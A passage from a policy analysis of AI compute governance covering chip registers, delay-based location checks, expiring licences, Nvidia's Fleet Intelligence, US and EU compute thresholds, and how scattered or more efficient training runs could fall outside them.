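| 0.018% | 2,900 | 1.0 × 10^25 |

These are upper limits, since an organiser is unlikely to obtain every chip that a scheme misses. Still, a scheme would have to cover more than 99.98 per cent of chips to leave too few for a run of 10^25 FLOP in that time.

The stock has also grown since that count. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, 15.7 million H100-equivalents would have become about 41 million by December 2026, and 1 per cent of them could perform 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives a higher figure for the end of 2025, with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold and 16 million in operation.

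A regulator could not find the missing chips by subtracting the known ones from estimated sales, because most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have an error range of about 1.5-fold in either direction, far more than 1 per cent. The regulator would need a list of individual chips.

### A register of owners and transfers

A chip register would be such a list. The manufacturer would enter each chip's unique identifier at the factory, and later owners would record when the chip was sold, moved or destroyed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the register to the accounting for nuclear material and rates it as near-term. The first entries would be the easiest to get right, because fewer than two dozen plants were making sufficiently advanced chips in 2023.

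Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so inventories from these five companies would fill most of the register. The other 29 per cent came to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, some of them in countries that might refuse to take part. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

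Keeping the entries accurate after the first sale is harder. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) explains that an exported chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) suggests the export-control bureau BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party for this role.

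With a register, a regulator would notice a missing report, and inspectors would have a full list to sample from. If the register also recorded who controlled each owner, it could reveal that one company held 2,900 chips at 180 addresses through subsidiaries, but not that 180 independent owners were training a model together.

### Bounding a chip's location by signal delay

Owners can make false entries in the register, so the regulator also needs a way to check where a chip is. Satellite positioning is unsuitable. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that attackers can fake GPS signals and that real signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls.

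The main alternative measures signal delay. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the landmark records how long the exchange took. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time limits the distance:

d ≤ v(t − p) ÷ 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, t the round-trip time, p the shortest time in which the chip could sign its answer, and v the speed of the signal, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond in fibre. If the round trip takes 12 milliseconds and signing takes at least two, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, which gives a limit of 1,500 kilometres. If the landmark were in Singapore, either limit would rule out the chip being on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres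 away.

The formula gives a maximum distance, not a position. Busy networks and indirect cable routes make a chip look farther away than it is, by 100 kilometres for every extra millisecond in fibre, but they cannot make it look nearer. The method assumes that the signing key has never left the chip; otherwise, another machine could answer in its place.

Several landmarks can narrow the area. Suppose two landmarks are 1,000 kilometres apart, and the chip is within 500 kilometres of one and 700 kilometres of the other. The chip must then be where the two circles overlap, an area 200 kilometres wide and about 650 long.

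*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examined this method in detail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports the study's estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has secure hardware that could sign the answers.

CSET assessed whether five categories of location check were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay measurements met all four criteria. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and Tavenner reports that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurements in any of them. But CSET warns that location checks have significant shortcomings. It expects them mainly to produce leads for inspectors and make smuggling more expensive.

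Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* is more sceptical. It argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, partly because chips sit inside servers in opaque, many-layered systems, so their location means little without context. This objection has some merit even if the measurements work, because a customer in one country can use a chip in another.

A location check accurate to hundreds of kilometres can usually distinguish countries but not buildings. It would give much the same results for 2,900 chips in one data centre as for the same chips spread across 180 addresses in the surrounding region. If all the addresses were in permitted countries, every node would pass.

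### Licences that expire

A chip currently works whether or not its owner answers a regulator. Expiring licences would change that. Under a scheme called offline licensing, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes from a RAND analysis, a chip would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence ran out. Intel already sells some processor features in a similar way. A more detailed design, meant to be part of the AI chip itself, would work roughly as follows:

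1. The chip generates a random number.
2. The licensing authority signs a licence for that number, which grants an allowance of computation.
3. The chip checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits and accepts the allowance.
4. The allowance shrinks as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops working until it receives another licence.

Licences of this kind would also limit each owner's total compute, even if nobody could read a counter on the chip. An H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 10^21 FLOP in 30 days, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would use almost 10,000 such monthly allowances. The authority would notice if one company applied for all of them. If 180 unconnected owners each applied for 16 chips, it would find it as hard as before to see that the applications belonged together.

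Licensing raises serious political objections because whoever issues the licences can shut down other people's chips, including those of a foreign government. Some proposals would require several countries to agree, but nobody has worked out the details. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates remote shutdown as technically a research problem and politically speculative. US lawmakers have so far avoided it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the main bill on chip tracking, quotes a clause saying that the bill must not be read as requiring kill switches or geofencing.

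### Whether a limit on fast links still matters

Under the fixed-set proposal, chips in an approved group, or pod, could exchange data at full speed, but their links to all other chips would be slow. One version, which originated in a BIS request for comment, would limit outside links to less than 1 gigabyte per second. The aim was to stop anyone from combining small groups of chips into a cluster large enough for frontier training.

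Low-communication training has weakened the case for this rule. The proposed limit of one gigabyte per second equals 8 gigabits per second. Douillard and colleagues' simulations needed only one to five gigabits per second for models of up to 100 billion weights, and Pluralis-8B's volunteers had links of 200 megabits per second. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* models training over links of 100 megabits per second, an eightieth of the proposed limit, and finds that runs of more than 10^25 FLOP would still be feasible and that long signal delays make no significant difference.

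The size of the pod still matters because of its memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes between them. AdamW needs 12 bytes for each weight, including the weight itself, so a replica in such a pod could have at most

(1,280 × 10^9) ÷ 12 ≈ 107 billion weights.

By the 6ND formula, a model of that size would reach 10^25 FLOP after 15.6 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 trained on. To use 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would need about 780 trillion tokens, and most of that compute would be wasted because the model is too small to benefit from it. Chips with more memory or more compact number formats would raise the size limit somewhat. To train a model above the limit, the organiser would have to run a pipeline between pods over slow links. The largest completed run of that kind described here, Pluralis-8B, had only 8.6 billion weights.

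A fixed-set rule could therefore still hold back a frontier run while doing little to prevent one just above the EU's threshold. Manufacturers do not yet make chips with such a restriction. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no one has calculated which limit would stop frontier training without also hampering ordinary supercomputing.

### Flexible hardware guarantees

The sealed guarantee processor, one of the three designs for a trustworthy counter, could enforce several of these rules at once. It is part of an approach called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. The processor would encrypt and authenticate the data leaving the AI chip, count the chip's operations, and apply whatever rules governments had agreed on, such as an operating licence or a limit on location. If someone broke into the enclosure, the processor would erase its secrets and could permanently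 disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

This would help with scattered runs more than a register or a location check, because authenticated messages might let an inspector trace work from one node to the next. It is also the furthest from becoming a product. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the designers are confident that some version would work but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security. Strong physical protection could take several years to develop.

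### What Nvidia and US law require

Of these mechanisms, location checks have come closest to general use. Nvidia offers monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence, which it at first described as an optional service that customers would install themselves. A small program on each server sends Nvidia readings such as power draw, temperature and utilisation. On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the service also verifies attestation reports, either daily or on request. Nvidia says the service can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but does not verify attestation for those chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software infers location from server readings and communication delay.

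On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software. These cloud companies, which specialise in renting out AI chips, will use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the announcement as part of a shift away from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

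The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Even if each counted as three H100s, they would make up only about 2 per cent of the December 2025 stock. The new requirement does not apply to American neoclouds, companies that use their own chips, or chips from other manufacturers. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

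Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected training from readings similar to Fleet Intelligence's. A regulator might be able to use Fleet Intelligence's readings to do the same, but Nvidia presents the BIS audits as checks of identity and location.

Congress may make location checks compulsory for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed a version in March 2026, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported chips to have a mechanism that helps show whether they have been diverted. The mechanism could be an on-site inspection, a delay measurement or a company attestation, which here means a statement by the company, not a signed report from the chip. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections,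 so owners could prepare for them.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures, though they never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The Fleet Intelligence requirement followed within three weeks and makes Foster's account more plausible.

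The Act is one of three chip-security bills that the Senate considered adding to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions. Congress had not settled the final text by early December. If it adopts the committee's version of the Act, the system will not cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. The Act could then help catch smugglers, but it would not help detect a training run scattered across American sites.

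The November 2026 rule on remote access covers customers abroad who use chips without moving them. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects it to affect Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore in particular. Nvidia is applying the rule worldwide and supports legislation to give it a firmer legal basis. The rule depends on what suppliers know about their customers and requires no new feature on the chip.

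### Smuggled chips and older chips

Smugglers have already moved more chips than the 1 per cent in the opening example. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips illegally entered China in 2024 and 2025. If each was equal to an H100, they made up nearly 3 per cent of the December 2025 stock and could perform about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The chips probably went to many buyers, so one organiser could use only some of them.

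The estimate is very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum, but statisticians must guess how much remains hidden. The true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times if 90 per cent is. As a partial check, Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia.

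Older chips with lawful owners are a much larger group. A software update could add location checks to many H100s already in use, but secure counters and expiring licences need new hardware. Suppose that from some date every new chip had these features and that total capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year. Without retirements, the older chips' share would fall like this:

| Years after the change | Older chips' share of capacity |
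|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 5.7% |
| 4 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0.8% |

The share would take almost five years to fall to 1 per cent. Development would come first and might take 18 months to four years, so the whole change could take six to nine years. It would take longer if sales growth slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster rise in 2023.

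Older chips' falling share is misleading for a fixed threshold, because new sales do not reduce the number of old chips. Even if all new chips had had these features since December 2025, the 15.7 million older H100-equivalents would remain, and 2,900 of them could perform 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That risk shrinks only as the chips wear out or their owners scrap them. Epoch AI notes that AI chips generally last several years, though their exact lifetime is disputed. Older chips lose importance sooner for frontier runs, because those runs keep getting larger.

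### Consumer graphics cards

Epoch AI's count includes only dedicated AI chips, so it leaves out the graphics cards in gaming computers. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end card from 2022, has a peak speed of about 165 trillion FLOP/s in a number format common in training, a sixth of an H100's speed. A million such cards would equal about 170,000 H100s, slightly more than the 1 per cent in the opening example. About 17,500 RTX 4090s could perform 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

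Memory is the tighter constraint. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model with 2 billion weights at 12 bytes each, with nothing left for intermediate results. That model would have to process more than 800 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, over 50 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. For a model with 100 billion weights, every replica would need a pipeline of at least 50 cards connected over home internet. Pluralis-8B showed that volunteers can run a pipeline, but it used less than a three-hundredth of 10^25 FLOP.

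Most proposals leave out consumer cards for a practical reason, as well as for the lack of attestation and Shavit's objection to policing personal computers. A register would have to list millions of private owners to guard against training runs that must recruit thousands of volunteers, which is hard to do in secret. A company that bought 17,500 cards for itself would not need volunteers, but sellers could report orders of that size without registering anyone who buys a single card.

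## What compute thresholds count and what they miss

Registers, licences and signed records can show who holds chips and how hard those chips are working. Legal thresholds then determine which of that work concerns the regulator. Most thresholds now in force count the total compute used for one model, wherever the chips were. Splitting a run across 180 sites therefore doesn't change the organiser's legal duties, but it does make the run harder for anyone else to find.

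### The limits and whom they bind

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to a model, and the duties fall on its provider. The provider, who may be in any country, is whoever develops the model or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the provider can try to rebut this with evidence such as benchmark scores. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is equally capable.

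The Commission's guidelines add a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A model trained with more compute than this normally counts as general-purpose if it generates language or turns text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although a free and open-source licence removes the duty to document. Covenant-72B and Consilience 40B are above this threshold. EU law therefore already covers models from the largest internet training runs if someone places them on the EU market.

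California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including operations used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The duties fall on the "frontier developer", the person who trained the model or initiated its training. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

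New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The amended law closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the threshold in the state laws as 10^26 operations. Illinois has since also passed a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

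Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, set compute thresholds for training runs and for single-site clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* gives the training-run thresholds as 10^26 FLOP in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The reporting threshold for clusters was a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. A cluster just below that speed could perform 10^26 operations in about a month, so even a run at one site could pass the general training threshold without triggering the cluster threshold.

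The strictest limits come from a treaty proposed by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban initial training runs above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23, and would monitor runs from 10^22 upwards. Owners would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The treaty would have allowed INTELLECT-1, Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B, but only with monitoring.

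In early December 2026, members of Congress were discussing three frontier-AI proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares mainly by the powers they would create. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verifiers and set no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version of FRONTIER, from July, had a compute threshold like California's. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) gives it as more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later substantial modification.

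| Rule | Status | Limit | What the limit measures | Who bears the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP | A model's cumulative training compute | The provider |
| California SB 53 | Enacted 2025 | 10^26 operations | The same, including later modifications | Whoever trained the model or initiated its training |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 10^26 operations | A model's training compute | The developer |
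| Order 14110, runs | Revoked | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological data | A training run | The developer |
| Order 14110, clusters | Revoked | 10^20 operations per second | Linked chips in one data centre | The company holding the cluster |
| MIRI's treaty, runs | Proposal | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, monitoring from 10^22 | A training run | The developer, under national law |
| MIRI's treaty, clusters | Proposal | 16 H100-equivalents | A group of chips | The cluster's owner, under national law |
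| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill | 10^26 operations | A model's training compute | Whoever trained the model or initiated its training |

An inspector can check a limit on cluster size by counting chips, without knowing what they compute. That makes it easier to enforce than a limit on the compute used in a training run, but an organiser can stay below it by splitting the run across smaller groups of chips. Splitting the run doesn't avoid a limit on its total compute, but enforcing that limit requires someone to know the total across all the groups.

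In practice, regulators rely on developers to report their own models. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects an estimate before the main training run begins, since a developer has to reserve the chips by then. It can fine a provider that fails to notify it, but it must first learn that the model exists. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027, and one criterion is whether someone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

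### What goes into the total

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. Its guidelines then list several exceptions.

| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Initial training and fine-tuning | Testing the finished model |
| Generating private training data, including samples the developer discards | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
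| Training of any weights that the developer merges or starts from | Training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from |
| Any other compute that directly updates the weights | Training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Failed experiments, and calculations repeated to save memory |

A trustworthy counter on a chip would record much of the right-hand column along with the left, so the device records would add up to more than the legal total. For example, repeating the whole forward pass to save memory adds 2ND operations to the usual 6ND, an increase of a third. A regulator that found 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in the records of a suspected run would still need the developer's logs to show that the run had passed the threshold.

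The rules also leave room for dispute about whether unused work in a scattered run counts. The Covenant-72B run left out nearly a third of its active participants' work. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed them to make the selection. Unused contributions to a shared run resemble the discarded samples, but they also resemble a failed experiment, which doesn't count.

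### Who develops a volunteer run

Under the Commission's guidelines, when a consortium has several people or organisations develop a model and then places it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it can be the consortium itself. The Commission decides case by case. Pluralis clearly fits the role of coordinator, since it admitted the volunteers to Pluralis-8B and saved the full model. Covenant AI also fitted it until it left the Bittensor network. For the participants who restarted that network, the most likely provider is the group itself, and an authority cannot easily fine an informal group of strangers in many countries.

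A volunteer project might also argue that it hasn't placed anything on the market. Under the AI Act, that phrase covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A network that rewards participants with a tradable token would have trouble denying that it is commercial, but hobbyists who gave their model away would have a better case.

The Teutonic-I relay also makes it hard to decide who has a provider's duties. Someone who modifies an existing model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If each contributor to a relay adds the same amount of compute, the second adds 100 per cent of the total so far, the third 50 per cent, and the fourth exactly a third, which is not enough. Nobody after the third contributor would become a provider, even if the two-hundredth carried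 the model past 10^25 FLOP. Every contribution would count towards the model's cumulative total, but a regulator could assign the duties only by treating the contest's organiser as the coordinator.

If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines substitute a limit of a third of 10^23 FLOP for a model without systemic risk. About ten H100s could perform that much computation in 100 days, so a serious contributor to a model with an unknown history could still become its provider.

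California's definition applies to a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of compute. On a literal reading, a volunteer who lends eight chips to a run of 10^26 operations has done neither, and the duties fall on whoever started the run intending to use that much compute. If a network grew past the limit without anyone planning it, it is unclear who the developer would be. A volunteer network would also be unlikely to have the $500 million in revenue that triggers the duty to publish a safety framework.

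Revenue tests can miss companies too. A federal draft from June 2026 applied only to developers above a minimum revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, objects that a well-funded lab with no revenue could train frontier models and have no duties under the draft. The July version of FRONTIER closed this gap for its basic duties by applying them to any developer above 10^26 operations. It used revenue and spending tests only for the heavier ones.

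Another option is to regulate the companies that supply computing power. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, also covered compute providers and auditors. A provider is easier to identify than the organiser of a volunteer training run, but regulating providers would not help where the participants own their chips.

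### Magic's 50-fold saving

All of these rules depend on compute being a reasonable guide to what a model can do. That relationship changes as developers learn to train more efficiently. Seferis and Fist estimate that training efficiency improves about threefold a year. The start-up Magic has reported a much larger efficiency gain.

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) describes a model that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. Magic says training took around half of GPT-3's compute and cost about $500,000. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so Magic's model took roughly 1.6 × 10^23 and DeepSeek's roughly 8 × 10^24. Magic therefore used a third of Covenant-72B's compute to match a model whose own compute was just below the EU's threshold.

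Magic made its comparison in three steps:

1. It trained models of increasing size with its own method, from about 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP.
2. It measured how well each one predicted text that it had not seen in training. The measure was bits per byte, which is lower when the predictions are better.
3. It drew a curve through the results and read off the compute at which its own method would equal each rival model.

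The compute savings depend on the text and on which model Magic is compared with. The next table shows how many times more compute each open model used than Magic would need for the same score.

| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private computer code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Recent research papers | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Computer science papers only | 120 | 108 | 69 |
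| Mathematics papers only | 21 | 16 | 22 |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 127 | 58 | 15 |

To make the test fairer, Magic removed documents that overlapped with its training data and had another company, Fireworks, confirm the rival models' scores. But Magic builds models for programming and AI research and deliberately gave less attention to subjects such as local news and sport, so its advantage is smaller outside its priority areas. The test also measured how well the models predict text rather than how well they complete tasks. The results are therefore strong evidence that Magic's pretraining needs less compute, but weaker evidence that the finished product would be as useful or as dangerous as one built on DeepSeek's model.

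The rivals in the table are not the most efficient models either. Magic estimates that Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark improved on Kimi K2 by factors of 2.5 and 3.3. If those gains apply to code, Magic's advantage over them is about

31 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 12 and 31 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 9.

That is still a large lead for a company without a frontier-sized cluster. Magic attributes it to tens of changes in the model's design, optimiser, training objective and data. Other developers could probably find many of these themselves. Kimi K3 came out about a year after K2, so its 2.5-fold gain is also close to the threefold yearly rate.

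### When 10^25 FLOP comes within reach

Suppose that a certain ability takes 10^25 FLOP today. Covenant-72B fell short of that by a factor of about 21. If the compute needed for the ability falls by a factor a each year, and the largest internet run grows by a factor b, the gap closes after

t = ln(21) ÷ ln(a × b) years.

With a threefold efficiency gain and no growth at all in the runs (b = 1), this gives

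ln(21) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 2.8 years,

or the autumn of 2029. The next table shows other combinations.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Runs stay the same size | Runs grow threefold a year | Runs grow fivefold | Runs grow 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4.4 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| Threefold | 2.8 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |
| Tenfold | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |

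Low-communication training wastes some compute. Epoch AI estimates a 1.5-fold penalty for eight nodes, which would add about four months to the 2.8 years. The growth rates matter much more. Training runs over the internet have probably grown by less than threefold a year since INTELLECT-1, which suggests a date between 2028 and 2029.

An organiser who already had Magic's method would not have to wait. On Magic's figures, a run the size of Covenant-72B would be worth

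(4.8 × 10^23) × 50 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

of DeepSeek-style training, even after the penalty. This assumes that the method works as well with replicas that rarely communicate, which is uncertain because it depends on many delicate choices about the optimiser. It also assumes that the organiser could obtain equally good data. But the legal total for such a run would be 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's threshold, and an honest record from every chip would confirm it.

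### Ability that comes from elsewhere

Efficiency gains reduce the compute a given model needs. Other techniques move some of the compute to a stage that the laws count only partly or not at all.

Reinforcement learning is the best covered. California's law names it, and the Commission counts both the updates to the weights and the generation of private training data. In INTELLECT-2, where volunteers' machines wrote the answers, generating them took 4.5 times as much compute as updating the weights. The exception for publicly accessible data could matter here. If it applied to answers that an open project published, the project could leave out

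4.5 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 82 per cent

of its compute. The Commission probably did not have this case in mind, and it could close the gap with a sentence in its next revision.

The totals exclude inference compute, the computation a model does while answering. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from late 2024, described this as a serious weakness when OpenAI released o1. That model was an early one trained to reason at length before answering, which is now a standard feature. Its answers seemed to improve when it had more time, and the essay said that neither version then available would probably have met SB 1047's definition of a covered model.

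The amounts involved can be large. At two operations per weight and token, a model with 72 billion weights that writes a hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each uses

2 × (72 × 10^9) × 100 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP

on a single problem. A million such problems would take 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, almost a third of the compute that trained Covenant-72B. This work suits scattered hardware even better than training does, because the attempts don't depend on one another. Two groups with the same model could therefore have quite different abilities, depending on how many chips they could run it on.

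Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose the parent took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about as much as Grok 4, and uses 100 billion weights for each token. It writes two trillion tokens, and a model with 30 billion weights learns from them:

Writing the text: 2 × (100 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP

Training the new model: 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP

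The new model's legal total in the EU is 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which excludes the parent's 5 × 10^26 and is less than a tenth of the threshold. There is a reasonable argument for this rule, since the parent's provider already has the full set of duties, and counting the same training again for every descendant would extend those duties to thousands of small models. But the descendant may inherit some of the parent's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Learning from a stronger model is also an obvious way for a volunteer network with limited hardware to get more ability from the same chips.

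### Whether to keep the thresholds

The European Commission concedes that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for a model's abilities, but considers it the most suitable test at present, mostly for practical reasons. Compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number. Developers can estimate it fairly easily before training starts, whereas they can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a high threshold is a simple way to do that.

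On this view, the threshold is a first filter that selects models for closer examination, so it does not need to measure danger precisely. Legislators have also provided for corrections. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure or add benchmarks without new legislation, and California must review its definitions every year. A federal bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024), would have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes at least every two years.

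Hyperdimensional's essay replies that no adjustment can satisfy both of a threshold's purposes. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies pass a fixed limit, so legislators have to raise it. But as training gets more efficient, the abilities that worried them appear in models further below the limit. The essay considers thresholds useful for roughly identifying the largest companies' models over the next few years, but for little else.

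The laws themselves reflect these two purposes. The AI Act's definition of high-impact abilities refers to the most advanced models of the day, and the Commission expects that level to rise. California's review, too, is meant to keep the definition at the frontier. Yet the same California law warns that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and could require further legislation. If the EU had started from 10^25 FLOP when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, the two aims would have led to very different limits by December 2026:

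Following the frontier, at fivefold growth a year: 10^25 × 5^2.34 ≈ 4 × 10^26 FLOP

Following a fixed level of ability, at threefold efficiency gains: 10^25 ÷ 3^2.34 ≈ 8 × 10^23 FLOP

The higher limit would exclude any volunteer run likely in the next few years. The lower one is less than twice the size of Covenant-72B. A regulator worried about anyone having dangerous abilities needs a limit close to the lower one, while a regulator that mainly wants to oversee the leading companies can use the higher.

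Critics and legislators have proposed several replacements for compute thresholds or additions to them. According to the California Assembly's analysis, SB 1047 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million. Hyperdimensional's essay notes that a cost condition effectively raises the threshold as computing gets cheaper. At the price implied by Magic's figures, 10^26 operations would cost about $300 million, so the condition would start to exclude runs of that size once prices fell by two-thirds. The rising threshold protects small companies but worsens the problem of efficient, dangerous models.

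Direct tests of ability handle that problem better. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test a company's models before the company used them internally or released them. It would also let the regulator limit how fast abilities grow or restrict the "inputs" to development, which could include compute. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Hyperdimensional's essay expresses doubt that governments can control AI development by default. It argues that they should build institutions that can keep order when capable models are widely available, and warns that heavy-handed control would lead developers to hide their work.

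Ability tests are clearly better than a FLOP total for judging a model that a regulator already knows about, including a volunteer model that anyone can download. They cannot find a secret model, because evaluators need access to the model or to the company that made it. Compute is still one of the few things a hidden run cannot do without, but efficiency gains make it harder to use for finding such runs. A run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP would need only about 240 H100s for 100 days, or 15 nodes of 16 H100s each. Inspectors sampling chips at random from the world's stock would have to check about 200,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding one that took part, compared with 16,000 for a run at the EU's present threshold.

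## What a scattered run above the thresholds would cost

The price would partly determine whether anyone tried to train a large model in secret on scattered hardware. Robi Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, estimated that price in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a May 2026 paper for a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Rahman imagines one well-funded developer whose nodes each have at most the computing power of 16 H100s, the limit above which MIRI's proposed treaty would require registration. The nodes are connected by internet links of 100 megabits per second, and the run can last up to 740 days. The estimate covers only pretraining, because Rahman considers later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning easier to spread out.

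### Four losses and a correction for model size

Rahman starts with C_raw, the number of operations that the chips perform for training. The next step is to multiply it by an efficiency factor η, which is itself a product of four factors:

C_local = C_raw × η

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

C_local is central-equivalent compute, the amount a run in one data centre would need to train the same model equally well. Each factor is 1 if nothing is lost.

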